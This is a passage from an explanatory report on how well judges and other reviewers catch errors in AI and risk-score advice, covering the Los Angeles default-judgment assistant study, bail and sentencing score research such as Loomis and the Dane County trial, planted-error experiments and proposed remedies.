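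It seems modest to assume that a wrong judgment does twice as much harm as a wrong rejection. A wrong judgment may take part of someone's wages, while a wrong rejection often only delays the debt buyer, especially if an experienced attorney rereads the file before the court refuses the request. The assistant helped the students catch only one more defective case, which could easily be chance, so its most useful effect on this measure was to halve the number of false alarms.

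### When the assistant was wrong

The assistant gave a wrong recommendation about 7% of the time, or roughly 100 times across the 204 reviews. Students who used it caught most of these errors, but students without it answered more of the same questions correctly. Some assisted students had therefore accepted a wrong recommendation on a question they would probably have got right alone, which is a fairly clear example of automation bias. This affected only a few cases per requirement, and the students gained more from the assistant's correct recommendations than they lost from its wrong ones.

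A failure to prove who had owned the debt was hard to find with or without help. Six reviews involved this defect, and each group caught it in three of them. A reviewer must follow the debt from one company to the next and decide whether the documents support every transfer, and a link to one transfer doesn't show that another is missing.

The links may still explain much of the assistant's benefit. The assistant saved 30% to 34% of the time on the four requirements that made students search several pages for a particular fact. It saved 7% on proof of the debtor's agreement and 18% on the chain of ownership, and neither saving was statistically significant. We would expect this pattern if the links mainly replaced searching. However, no group received recommendations without links, so *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* can't show how much of the gain came from the links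 or whether they reduced automation bias.

The researchers cite an earlier experiment with 206 law students that compared two ways of presenting legal complaints. AI highlighting cut the time students needed by 30% with no measurable loss of quality, while AI summaries improved neither speed nor quality. This raises doubts about software like Learned Hand, which relies heavily on summaries, although its links to the file may make its summaries more useful.

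Links also expose some errors better than others. If the assistant quotes the wrong contract as proof of the debt, the reviewer can click the link and see the mistake. But if it gives 2022 as the date of the last payment and overlooks a conflicting bank record from 2018, the quotation will look sound, and she would have to search the rest of the file to find the record.

### Document checks and contested motions

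These findings apply to checks that have a right answer, such as whether a declaration is signed. Two careful judges may disagree about whether the evidence leaves a real dispute for trial, so the findings can't show whether Learned Hand's drafts improve rulings on summary judgment motions, let alone rulings on whether racial bias affected a conviction.

The same limit applies to the study's test for bias. The researchers replaced the defendants' names in 155 cases with names typical of different racial groups and genders, and found that the assistant's accuracy differed by less than one percentage point. This is reassuring for a tool that looks up dates and balances, but it is little evidence about software that must judge whether a prosecutor's words had a racial meaning. A Los Angeles public defender told CalMatters that this task was far beyond AI.

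Even for debt cases, the experiment differed from ordinary court work. The students were new to the task and used the assistant for a few hours, so the experiment can't show whether attorneys would become careless after months of mostly correct recommendations. The students also had more time than court staff, and they had an explicit checklist, which the court's standard procedure lacks.

The checklist may matter as much as the AI. Students without the assistant caught eight of the 11 most serious defects, while the court had caught none of six. The comparison is rough, because the students had more time and rejected many sound cases, but it suggests that a court could improve its review considerably without AI. The Stanford researchers are planning a year-long study inside the Los Angeles court. If one group of attorneys there received only the checklist and a few more minutes per case,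 the study could show how much the assistant adds beyond that.

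## Judges and risk scores in bail and sentencing

The Los Angeles experiment lasted four hours and used students. American judges have worked with risk scores in real cases for more than two decades, with the power to override them, and researchers have studied the results in several places. This is the oldest record of judges accepting or rejecting an algorithm's advice. The scores come from older statistical methods, not language models, so the findings apply only partly to drafted judgments.

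### How a score is built and shown

After an arrest, a judge decides whether to release the defendant before trial, and on what terms. To build a risk score for this decision, statisticians search the records of past defendants for facts associated with missed hearings or new arrests, and assign points to each fact.

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), one of the best-known bail scores, uses the defendant's age and criminal history but not race or gender. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that its designers seem to have weighted these factors using logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, and rounded the weights to make scoring easier. The judge sees two six-level scores, one for missing court and one for new crime, and a yes-or-no flag for new violent crime.

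In Dane County, Wisconsin, a fixed formula turns these three results into a recommendation that the judge either require cash bail, which the defendant must deposit to go free, or accept a signature bond, which requires no deposit. The formula also reflects the county's resources and how much misbehaviour it will tolerate, so the recommendation is partly a policy choice. Statistics can't determine, for example, whether a 35% chance of missing court is too high.

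These tools are moderately accurate. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six bail scores in which the area under the curve ranged from 0.64 to 0.73. This is the chance that a randomly chosen defendant who later misbehaved had a higher score than a randomly chosen defendant who did not. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect prediction 1. At 0.7, the tool ranks about three in ten of these pairs incorrectly, so a judge who can recognise its mistakes has many to correct.

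### State v. Loomis

Some states also give judges risk scores at sentencing. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin issued a leading ruling on this practice in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). The case concerned COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores a defendant from one to ten on each of three risks: misconduct before trial, reoffending and violent reoffending. Its developer, Northpointe, treated how it weighted the factors behind the scores as a trade secret.

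Prosecutors said Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The report prepared for his sentencing rated him high on all three risk measures. It included a warning that the scores were not intended to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether someone goes to prison. The prosecutor nevertheless told the judge that the scores were factors in choosing the sentence. The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's record under supervision and the risk scores. He imposed consecutive sentences totalling eleven years, six of them in prison.

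Loomis argued that the score violated his right to due process because he could not check its secret formula, it described a group rather than him, and it took his gender into account. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin rejected all three arguments without dissent. It said that Loomis could check the 21 questions and answers about his record and argue that the score was wrong. It accepted that COMPAS identifies high-risk groups rather than high-risk individuals, so a young, unemployed man with an early first arrest may get a high violence score without ever having been violent. But it expected judges to allow for this. It also thought that ignoring gender would make the score less accurate for both men and women.

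The court did restrict how judges may use the score:

- it may not determine whether someone goes to prison, or how severe the sentence is;
- it may not be the deciding factor in whether someone can live safely under supervision in the community;
- the judge must explain which other factors independently support the sentence.

Every report with a COMPAS score must now list these limits. It should also warn the judge that the weight given to each factor is secret, that the scores describe groups rather than individuals, that some studies question their fairness to minorities, that nobody had tested the tool on Wisconsin's population, and that its designers did not build it for sentencing.

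These limits are hard to apply. The court also allows judges to use a low score to divert an offender from prison, which means another offender may go to prison because his score was high. The rule against using a score as the deciding factor is also difficult to follow, because any score that changes the outcome of a close case has decided it, while one that never changes an outcome has no effect on anyone's sentence.

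The court was satisfied partly because the trial judge later said that the sentence "would have been exactly the same" without COMPAS. He may have been right, but as in the Colombian ChatGPT case, the evidence came from the judge himself, and he had not recorded a sentence before he saw the score.

The case also gives reason to doubt that the warnings work. Loomis's report already contained one, and both the prosecutor and the judge used the score anyway. The Wisconsin Supreme Court treated that warning as proof that the judge knew the score's limits, and required more warnings. The warnings also don't explain how to correct a score, so a judge who reads that COMPAS may overrate the risk of minority offenders still doesn't know whether to treat an eight as a seven.

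Two justices wrote separately. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack stressed that a judge may consider the score but not rely on it, a distinction that is less clear in practice. Justice Shirley Abrahamson would have required judges to discuss the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record, which would give an appeal court something to check. She also admitted that the justices did not understand COMPAS. The court had refused to let Northpointe file a brief, then repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how the tool worked and got few answers. A trial judge with a full day of hearings is unlikely to understand it any better.

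### Outcomes that nobody sees

Loomis sets out how judges may use a risk score. To test whether a score improves judges' decisions, researchers must compare those decisions with what defendants later did, but they cannot observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released.

Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 12 of them miss court. An algorithm would also release 80, but it would jail 10 of the people she released, 4 of whom missed court, and release 10 of those she jailed. Under the algorithm, the number who miss court would be 8 plus however many of those 10 newly released defendants failed to appear. The total could therefore be anywhere from 8, if they all appeared, to 18, if none did, compared with 12 under the judge.

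A simple solution is to assume that jailed defendants would have behaved like released defendants with the same score. If 20% of those released defendants missed court, we add two to the eight, and the algorithm has fewer missed appearances than the judge, 10 to 12. But the judge may have jailed these ten for reasons missing from the data, such as a threat one of them made in the courtroom, in which case they would be riskier than released defendants with the same scores.

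Researchers call this the selective labels problem. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a second difficulty, omitted payoffs, in which judges have aims besides preventing misconduct. A judge who imprisons a low-risk fraudster may want to punish him or deter others, so her decision does not show that she misjudged his risk. Omitted payoffs matter less for bail where the law lets judges consider only the risk of misconduct.

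### The Dane County trial

The best way to learn how a risk score affects judges' decisions is to withhold it at random. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) report interim results from such a trial, covering 1,891 cases in Dane County. Chance determined whether the judge saw the PSA and its recommendation before choosing between cash bail and a signature bond. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call it the first field trial to randomise risk scores in this way.

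| Judge's decision and PSA's recommendation | Judge did not see the PSA (943 cases) | Judge saw the PSA (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Both signature bond | 54.1% | 57.3% |
| Both cash bail | 15.8% | 18.2% |
| Judge signature bond, PSA cash bail | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Judge cash bail, PSA signature bond | 9.4% | 7.4% |

*From Ben-Michael and colleagues.*

Judges who had not seen the PSA recommendation agreed with it in 69.9% of cases, and those who had seen it agreed in 75.5%. Seeing it therefore reduced disagreements by about a fifth. Judges who saw it still disagreed in about a quarter of cases, far more than the 10% in which Wisconsin's corrections department expects its own staff to disagree with COMPAS. The share of defendants who had to pay cash hardly changed, at 25.2% without the PSA and 25.6% with it.

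To measure accuracy, the researchers counted two kinds of mistake. A judge could give a signature bond to someone who then misbehaved, or demand cash from someone who would have behaved without it. The second kind can't be observed in any single case, but the two groups can be compared because random assignment should give each about the same share of people who would behave on a signature bond. Suppose each group has 1,000 defendants, and 600 in the first group and 620 in the second receive a signature bond and behave. Judges in the second group must have spared about 20 more people an unnecessary demand for cash.

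On this measure, the PSA did not significantly change judges' error rates for missed hearings, new crimes or new violent crimes, and the estimates were fairly precise. Imai and colleagues had also found little overall effect in a first analysis, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), but saw tentative signs that the PSA made judges more lenient towards women and stricter towards men it rated as risky.

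Judges did not ignore the PSA, which changed at least 5.6% of their decisions by the trial's estimate. Each change either corrected a wrong decision or made a right one wrong. If accuracy really stayed the same, the PSA must have led judges to make about as many mistakes as it prevented.

No group in the trial had bail set using the PSA alone, so Ben-Michael and colleagues calculated the best and worst results this could have produced. In the group where judges did not see the PSA, it would have given a signature bond to 89 people from whom the judge required cash, and how they would have behaved is unknown. It would also have required cash from 195 people to whom the judge gave a signature bond, and their behaviour is known. If at least 90 of those 195 behaved, using the PSA alone would have led to more unnecessary cash requirements than the judge's decisions did, even if all 89 people in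 the first set would have behaved too.

The researchers found that the PSA alone would have demanded cash unnecessarily more often than judges did, without being significantly better at identifying people who went on to misbehave. For violent crime, judges alone did better than the PSA if an unnecessary demand for cash is considered at least about a third as bad as giving a signature bond to someone who then commits a violent crime. If the violent crime is considered ten times worse, the data don't clearly show which did better. No weighting, even a hundred to one, clearly favoured the PSA.

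They also had Llama 3, an open-source language model, make decisions from the PSA's inputs. Its decisions were also harsher than the judges' and less accurate overall. This is weak evidence about newer models or models that can read the whole file.

The PSA may have done badly partly because the county's formula is strict. It recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, while judges demanded it in about 25%. A tool could rank defendants well and still lead to many unnecessary demands for cash bail if officials set the threshold too low. To compare the skill of judges and algorithms, researchers need to keep the number of people released the same for both.

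### Judges who override well

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) compares bail judges with an algorithm that releases the same share of defendants. The judges work in a large mid-Atlantic city, one of the first places in the United States to introduce a bail score. The data start in October 2016, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*. If a judge releases 80% of defendants, the paper compares her with an algorithm that releases the 80% with the lowest scores. A judge who overrides the algorithm only because she is more lenient would do exactly as well as the algorithm in this comparison. If more of the defendants she releases misbehave, she is worse than the algorithm at predicting who will.

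The researchers estimate the unseen outcomes from differences between judges. The court assigns cases almost at random, so strict and lenient judges receive similar defendants. Among defendants below a given score, the researchers look at how misconduct rises as judges release more of them, then extend that trend to a hypothetical judge who releases them all. The result depends on extending the trend correctly, but they got similar answers with several methods.

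On average, overriding the algorithm raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of the 62 judges studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% did no better than if they had chosen whom to override at random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm, but they were only about six people, so the findings about what made them better are tentative.

The better judges were much less likely than their colleagues to have worked in law enforcement, but were similar in demographics, politics, years of experience and release rates. They also overrode the algorithm about as often, and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so a court could not have identified them by counting overrides.

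The better and weaker judges seem to have differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. Angelova and colleagues trained a second model to predict the judges' release decisions from the data available to the algorithm. The better judges outperformed the model's predictions of their decisions, so whatever else they noticed about a defendant must have helped. The weaker judges did worse than the predictions, so they would have done better by applying their usual habits to the recorded facts and ignoring everything else.

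Weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which is a poor predictor of risk, and relied more on money bail. They also became more likely to jail low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. In a survey, they attached more importance to demographic factors such as race, while the better judges attached more to mental health, drug use and whether the defendant had money.

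These results seem to contradict those from Dane County, where judges did better than the PSA. Holding the release rate equal may explain some of the difference, and the two places also used different algorithms. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi discuss a 2018 study by Kleinberg and colleagues, who trained a more advanced model on bail cases and also used differences in judges' leniency to estimate unseen outcomes. In their simulations, the model could cut crime by up to 24.7% or jailing by up to 41.9%. Judges had released defendants with a 75% predicted risk almost as often as those with a 48% risk. Whether judges beat algorithms therefore depends on the algorithm and on who chose its threshold.

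Public pressure can make judges follow an algorithm more closely without improving their decisions. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) reports that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Afterwards the judges returned to normal, and misconduct by defendants had hardly changed. Judges who answer to voters have a reason to avoid blame, and following a recommendation to detain is a safe way to do so.

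### Sentencing in Virginia

Virginia introduced a risk score for sentencing in 2003, mainly to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found that judges changed their sentences in response, but detected no improvement in public safety and no fall in imprisonment. In an earlier version of the study, they reported that defendants with high scores received longer sentences and those with low scores shorter ones, but they found no robust evidence that reoffending declined. Judges also seemed to use the scores less over time.

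These findings concern what judges and offenders did, so they don't require guesses about unseen behaviour. But Virginia, unlike Dane County, did not assign the scores at random, which makes it harder to rule out other causes.

According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, an offender's age, marital status and employment predicted more lenient departures by judges from the recommendations, while black offenders received longer sentences. The lenient departures may reflect aims other than preventing crime. For example, youth usually raises a risk score, but a judge may think a 19-year-old less to blame than a 40-year-old. If she gives him a shorter sentence for that reason and he reoffends, she has not necessarily made a mistake. The longer sentences for black offenders have no such justification, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi think they may reflect bias.

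Stevenson and Doleac also simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed the recommendations. Sentences would have been shorter and fewer people would have gone to prison, but reoffending would have been slightly higher. To estimate reoffending, they assumed that imprisoned offenders would, if released, have reoffended at the same rate as released offenders with the same score. If judges correctly picked out the more dangerous offenders at each score for prison, reoffending would have risen by more than they estimated.

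How officials present a score may matter as much as the prediction behind it. McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?* that when Kentucky officials added explicit bail recommendations to the risk predictions judges already had, judges' decisions changed even when the predictions stayed the same. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared cases with and without a recommendation and found that lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases. Albright thinks recommendations may change the consequences judges face for their decisions. If a released defendant commits a crime, for instance, the judge can point out that the official advice was to release him.

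Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have had modest effects at most. They cite a 2019 analysis of 22 observational studies in which risk scores were associated with 37% lower odds of imprisonment and 15% lower odds of reoffending. But more than half of those studies had a serious risk of bias, and the only randomised trial found no improvement in accuracy.

### From scores to drafted judgments

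Nearly all of this evidence concerns simple statistical tools. Most risk scores add up a few weighted facts, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found only one tool in use that relied on modern machine learning, at Pennsylvania's parole board. These tools produce a number, whereas a language model that drafts a judgment produces an argument.

Judges who often override scores may still follow drafts. A judge can ignore a score without extra work, but if she rejects a draft, she has to write her own. A draft also recommends a result and gives reasons for it, and in Kentucky a recommendation alone was enough to change decisions.

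Counting how often judges change AI drafts would probably say as little about their skill as counting overrides did in the mid-Atlantic city.

The judges who beat the algorithm there seem to have done so by using relevant facts it lacked. A judge reviewing a language model's draft has less of this advantage, because the model can read a psychiatric report or a witness statement, which a risk score does not take into account.

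Researchers can also check whether a defendant released on bail comes to court. No later event shows whether a judge was right about who broke a contract, so an experiment like Dane County's could show whether AI drafts change the results of contract cases, but not which results are right.

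## Experiments on whether reviewers catch wrong AI advice

Researchers who invent a case can decide the correct answer, have the AI give wrong advice on purpose, and count how many reviewers notice. But most participants are not judges, and no real defendant goes to prison because of their mistakes.

### Invented defendants and a faulty assistant

*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports two online experiments of this kind. In the first, 150 laypeople from Spain each read three criminal cases (a homicide, threats and a trespass). Each case had seven witness statements that all pointed towards guilt or all towards innocence, though two were somewhat ambiguous. A supposed AI system rated the defendant's probability of guilt as high or low. Its rating matched the statements in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third.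 The participants did not know how often it erred. The paper mentions no time limit.

Participants were randomly assigned to two groups. One group saw the AI's rating, confirmed or modified it, and then gave their own judgment. The other group gave their own judgment first, then saw the rating and confirmed or modified it. The options were a high, medium or low probability of guilt.

| Correct answers when the AI was wrong | AI's rating first (76 people) | Own judgment first (74 people) |
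|---|---|---|
| Own judgment | 36.8% | 66.2% |
| Confirming or modifying the AI's rating | 34.2% | 43.2% |

*From Agudo and colleagues, first experiment.*

Two-thirds of the people who judged before seeing the AI's wrong rating were right at first, but only 43% were right after they saw it. Their remaining lead of nine percentage points over the other group could easily be due to chance.

Only 25 of the 150 participants ended up with the same wrong rating as the AI, while 58 gave the correct one. The other 67 must have chosen "medium", like the judge in the earlier example who settled halfway between her own figure and the AI's. A court would miss errors of this kind if it counted only the wrong drafts that its judges accepted unchanged.

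The compromise was understandable. The AI was right in two cases out of three, and in the case it got wrong, participants who judged alone were about as accurate as the AI was overall. Someone who knew both figures would have had little reason to trust either answer over the other. However, the AI had no evidence that the participants lacked, so they could have resolved the conflict by rereading the witness statements. A judge who disagrees with a draft can likewise reread the file, if she has time.

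In the first experiment, 63% of participants who saw the AI's rating first correctly judged both cases in which the rating was right, compared with 35% of those who had not yet seen a rating. The second experiment did not replicate this result. If it were reliable, it would be a serious argument against having reviewers decide before they see the rating, because a useful AI is right more often than it is wrong.

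That experiment had 260 Spanish-speaking participants, mostly from Mexico and Spain, and nine cases with clearer evidence. The AI was wrong in three of them. Participants now gave their own judgment on a scale from 0 to 100. When the witnesses suggested innocence and the AI's rating suggested guilt, participants who saw the rating before judging put the probability of guilt at 28 on average, compared with 18 for those who judged first. When the witnesses suggested guilt and the AI's rating suggested innocence, the averages were 71 and 80, respectively. When the AI was right, the order made no significant difference.

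Deciding first again failed to protect the final answer. When participants confirmed or modified the AI's ratings, 31% of those who had judged first were right in all three cases where the AI was wrong, compared with 30% of the others. The success rate in each case was higher, at about two-thirds, if a participant's chance of being right was the same in every case and independent of the others. The response buttons may also explain some of the failures, since a person who privately rated guilt at 70 might reasonably choose "medium" when the only options were high, medium and low. That can't explain the fall from 66% to 43% in the first experiment, which used those three options throughout.

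Agudo and colleagues modelled the task on RisCanvi, which estimates the risk that prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. Officials there disagree with RisCanvi only 3.2% of the time, far less often than American judges override risk scores, even though only 18% of the prisoners it classifies as high-risk reoffend. One reason for the low rate of disagreement may be that an official who changes a rating needs another person to validate the change, whereas participants in the experiment only had to click a button. A judge with a finished AI draft is more like the official than the participants, because signing the draft is easier than replacing it.

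### Are judges any better?

Agudo and colleagues defend their use of laypeople by citing earlier research in which laypeople and professionals behaved alike. Judges are also susceptible to anchoring. The experiments that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi list, including one by Englich and colleagues from 2006, typically give all the judges the same invented case and vary a figure that should not affect the decision. *Invisible Judgments* (Dominguez Braswell, 2026) describes another, with 167 US federal magistrate judges. These experiments did not involve AI, so they don't show how often judges catch its errors, but they make it unlikely that legal training alone would stop a judge from moving towards the figure in a draft.

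Judges may also check less than they think. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 1975 study in which judges said they set bail by weighing the charges, criminal history, employment and local ties, but seemed to rely almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. In a later experiment with invented bail cases, a rule with only two factors best predicted the decisions of about three-quarters of the participants. A judge may sincerely report that she compared an AI draft with the whole file when she compared it with only one or two facts, so her account is weak evidence of how thorough the review was.

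Reviewers may catch errors about some groups of people more often than errors about others. Agudo and colleagues describe an experiment by Green and a co-author in which participants followed an algorithm more readily when it rated a black defendant as high-risk or a white defendant as low-risk. This could introduce discrimination that the software did not have. Suppose an algorithm makes errors on 10% of the defendants in each of two groups. If reviewers catch 60% of the errors in one group and 40% in the other, 4% of the first group and 6% of the second will still get a wrong decision.

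### A language model for 1,559 judges

The largest experiment with a language model in courts took place in Pakistan. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) randomly assigned 1,559 serving trial judges in 118 courts to three groups. The first received JudgeGPT, an assistant that draws on Pakistani statutes and case law, and training in how to use it. The second received JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law. The third received only the general course. Judges who received JudgeGPT used it while handling their ordinary caseload. Pakistan has fewer than two judges per 100,000 people, compared with 22 in the European Union.

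Districts with more judges who had JudgeGPT and the specific training resolved more cases. At the median level of exposure, the estimated gain was 1,848 cases a year, or 6.3%. Appeals fell slightly, and writing quality rose slightly. Mehmood and colleagues conclude that the extra output did not seem to lower quality.

None of these measures shows how often judges caught JudgeGPT's mistakes. Judges who had the assistant issued judgments containing more text that software classified as AI-generated, so the AI's words, and possibly some of its errors, were reaching the parties. Someone who loses because of an invented precedent may not appeal. The researchers measured writing quality by readability, length and an expert-validated language model assessment, but a well-written judgment can still misstate the law.

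Judges who had the specific training used JudgeGPT about four times as much as those who had only the general course. They also asked it fewer open-ended legal questions and gave it more text to summarise or improve. This change probably reduced their exposure to invented law, but it doesn't show that they became better at recognising it.

Researchers could use the chat logs to look up every citation that JudgeGPT gave a judge and count how many of the false ones appeared in her judgment. That would measure detection in real cases, at least for the errors that are easiest to verify.

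The studies that directly measured how often reviewers catch errors in language-model drafts tested people other than judges. The physicians mentioned at the start missed most of the errors planted in AI-drafted messages, while the law students in the Los Angeles default-judgment experiment caught most of the AI's errors. These results suggest that judges would miss a substantial share of the errors in AI drafts, but the size of that share is a guess.

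### Green's argument against relying on reviewers

Ben Green draws on evidence like this to argue that people cannot reliably do the checking that human oversight policies assign to them, because judging whether an algorithm's prediction is accurate is harder than making a prediction oneself, and training does not eliminate automation bias. He also argues that the policies do harm by making it easier for governments to adopt flawed tools. He wants agencies to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works before they adopt a tool.

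The second part of the argument depends on whether a human reviewer makes people more willing to accept an AI's decision. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to this in two experiments with 7,651 participants. They rated the fairness of sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions made by a human, by an algorithm, or by a human who consulted an algorithm's recommendation and kept the final say. People regard machine decisions as less fair than a human judge's, and adding the human reduced that gap. Participants rated the procedure, and the experiments did not measure whether the human corrected any errors. A court could therefore gain much of the public acceptance that comes with human review even if its reviewers approved everything.

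In an opinion quoted by Laux and Ruschemeier, the European Parliament warned that a human reviewer is not always a feasible corrective, and that people who trust AI too much lose the chance to practise their own skills. The final AI Act leaves this out.

A reviewer who catches a third of the AI's errors and introduces few of her own is better than none if the court would otherwise issue the AI's drafts unchecked. That is one answer to Green, but most courts would otherwise have a judge write the judgment herself, so the fair comparison is between a judge who reviews an AI draft and one who works without it. If the AI is wrong in 10% of cases and the reviewer catches a third of its errors, nearly 7% of judgments will still be wrong. That would be better than a judge who gets 10% wrong on her own, but worse than one who gets 5% wrong.

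Another reply to Green is that much of his evidence comes from outside the courts, and that American judges have not deferred to risk scores in the way he fears. But judges who override a tool freely may still override the wrong recommendations. The more promising reply is that courts can improve the conditions of review.

### Remedies that researchers have tested

Warnings are the easiest remedy to introduce, but studies of their effect conflict. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, found that warnings made people less likely to adopt a biased system's errors. Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, found that telling people to watch for particular kinds of error made very little difference. Their participants were searching images for T-shapes among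 L-shapes, which is very different from reading a judgment. A court should probably not rely on a warning alone.

People can also discount a tool's advice more appropriately if they know how accurate the tool is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) suggests helping users form accurate expectations of a system's performance. Agudo and colleagues, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, discuss a bail experiment in which participants learned that a program was right 68% of the time. They changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing its advice. But they had also made a prediction before they saw the advice, so we can't tell whether doing that or knowing the program's accuracy made them resistant. Resistance isn't an aim in itself, since some of the advice they rejected was right.

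Researchers have more often tested having people decide before they see the AI's advice. In another experiment by Green and his co-author, people estimated the risk that a defendant would miss court or be arrested before trial. Those who answered, saw an algorithm's estimate and then answered again were more accurate than those who saw the estimate first or not at all. In an experiment about the carbohydrates in food, people who answered first were less likely to accept wrong AI advice, though they still accepted some of it. Agudo and colleagues found that people's first answers were better, but that much of the gain was lost once they saw the AI's rating. On balance, deciding first seems to help, and it works best if something stops the judge from moving towards the AI's answer afterwards.

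Agudo and colleagues therefore propose that the judge decide without AI help. The AI would then give a second opinion and flag possible errors, and a third person or a committee would settle any disagreement. Chinese courts that flag unusual sentences already do something similar, with a court leader as the third person. If the judge and the AI disagreed in a quarter of cases, the third person would have to review only those. But nobody would review a case in which both made the same mistake, and the third person could be biased towards either answer. Hiding which answer came from the AI would reduce that risk. The proposal follows from the experiments, but Agudo and colleagues did not test it.

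Links from each statement to its source make some errors easy to find, although the Los Angeles experiment could not isolate the links' effect. A tool's reports of its own confidence would be a poor substitute. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) tested language models on Indian contract law and found that they did well on established principles but made confident errors about recent changes to a statute. The rate of confident errors reached 31.7%. A judge who checked only the passages the model marked as uncertain would have missed these errors.

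Software can also do part of the checking. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, planted citation errors in 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs and had five AI models look for them. GPT-5 found 84.4% of the errors, a considerably larger share than the physicians found in their messages, although citations are easier to verify. Its F1 score, which combines the share of errors found with the share of alarms that are correct, was only 55.0%. If the two figures describe the same results, about 41% of its alarms were correct. A clerk would have to take each alarm seriously even though most were false. Newer models may do better, and the same excerpts could be used to compare them with clerks.

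### Why rare errors are harder to catch

As the software improves, reviewers may become more likely to miss each remaining error. Matzen and colleagues varied the accuracy of the AI in their visual search task. People performed better overall with a more accurate AI, but in many cases they were also more likely to overlook its errors.

Part of the explanation is that a reviewer learns from experience what to expect. If the last 50 drafts were right, she reads the next one to follow its argument and stops testing each statement against the file. Checking also becomes less rewarding. Suppose a judge spends 30 minutes checking each draft, catches 60% of the wrong ones and mistakenly suspects 5% of the right ones:

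| Wrong drafts | Share of her suspicions that are correct | Checking time per error caught |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 75% | 4 hours |
| 5% | 39% | 17 hours |
| 1% | 11% | 83 hours |

*Illustrative figures.*

At an error rate of 1%, she catches about one error every two weeks, and nearly nine out of ten of her suspicions are unfounded. She can check as well as before, but she has good reason to check less, especially if her court counts the cases she closes. The table is based on her still catching 60% of wrong drafts, which is the figure most likely to fall.

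A fall in the share of errors that judges catch can cancel out the benefit of better software. If 10% of AI drafts are wrong and judges catch 60% of the errors, 4% of judgments are wrong after review. If the developer halves the error rate to 5% but judges then catch only 20%, 4% are still wrong. A court that tested the software without its judges would find half as many errors, even though its final judgments were no more accurate.

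People may also check more after they have encountered an error. In a survey of 380 Indian law students, *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* found that those who had come across invented citations reported verifying AI output more often. These data are self-reported, and careful students may be the ones who notice invented citations in the first place. The finding is still consistent with the idea that reviewers need to see errors from time to time to look for them.

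A court could expose its judges to errors more often by planting some in the drafts it gives them. If 1% of drafts are wrong and the court plants an error in another 4%, a judge who reviews ten drafts a week will see an error about every two weeks instead of every ten weeks. This would also show what share of errors the judges catch, as would the one-off test on closed files suggested for the AI Act. The experiments described here used planted errors to measure detection, but did not test whether planting them regularly improves it.

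A planted error that a judge misses must never reach the parties, so the court would have to use copies of closed files or have the software restore the correct text before anything is issued. Judges may resent the tests, particularly if court leaders see individual results. The planted errors would also have to resemble the ones that matter. A wrong date is easy to plant and fairly easy to find, so a court that planted only wrong dates would overestimate how well its judges catch errors. It should also leave something out of some drafts, such as the borrower's receipt or the defendant's best argument, because a judge can find omissions only by going back to the file.
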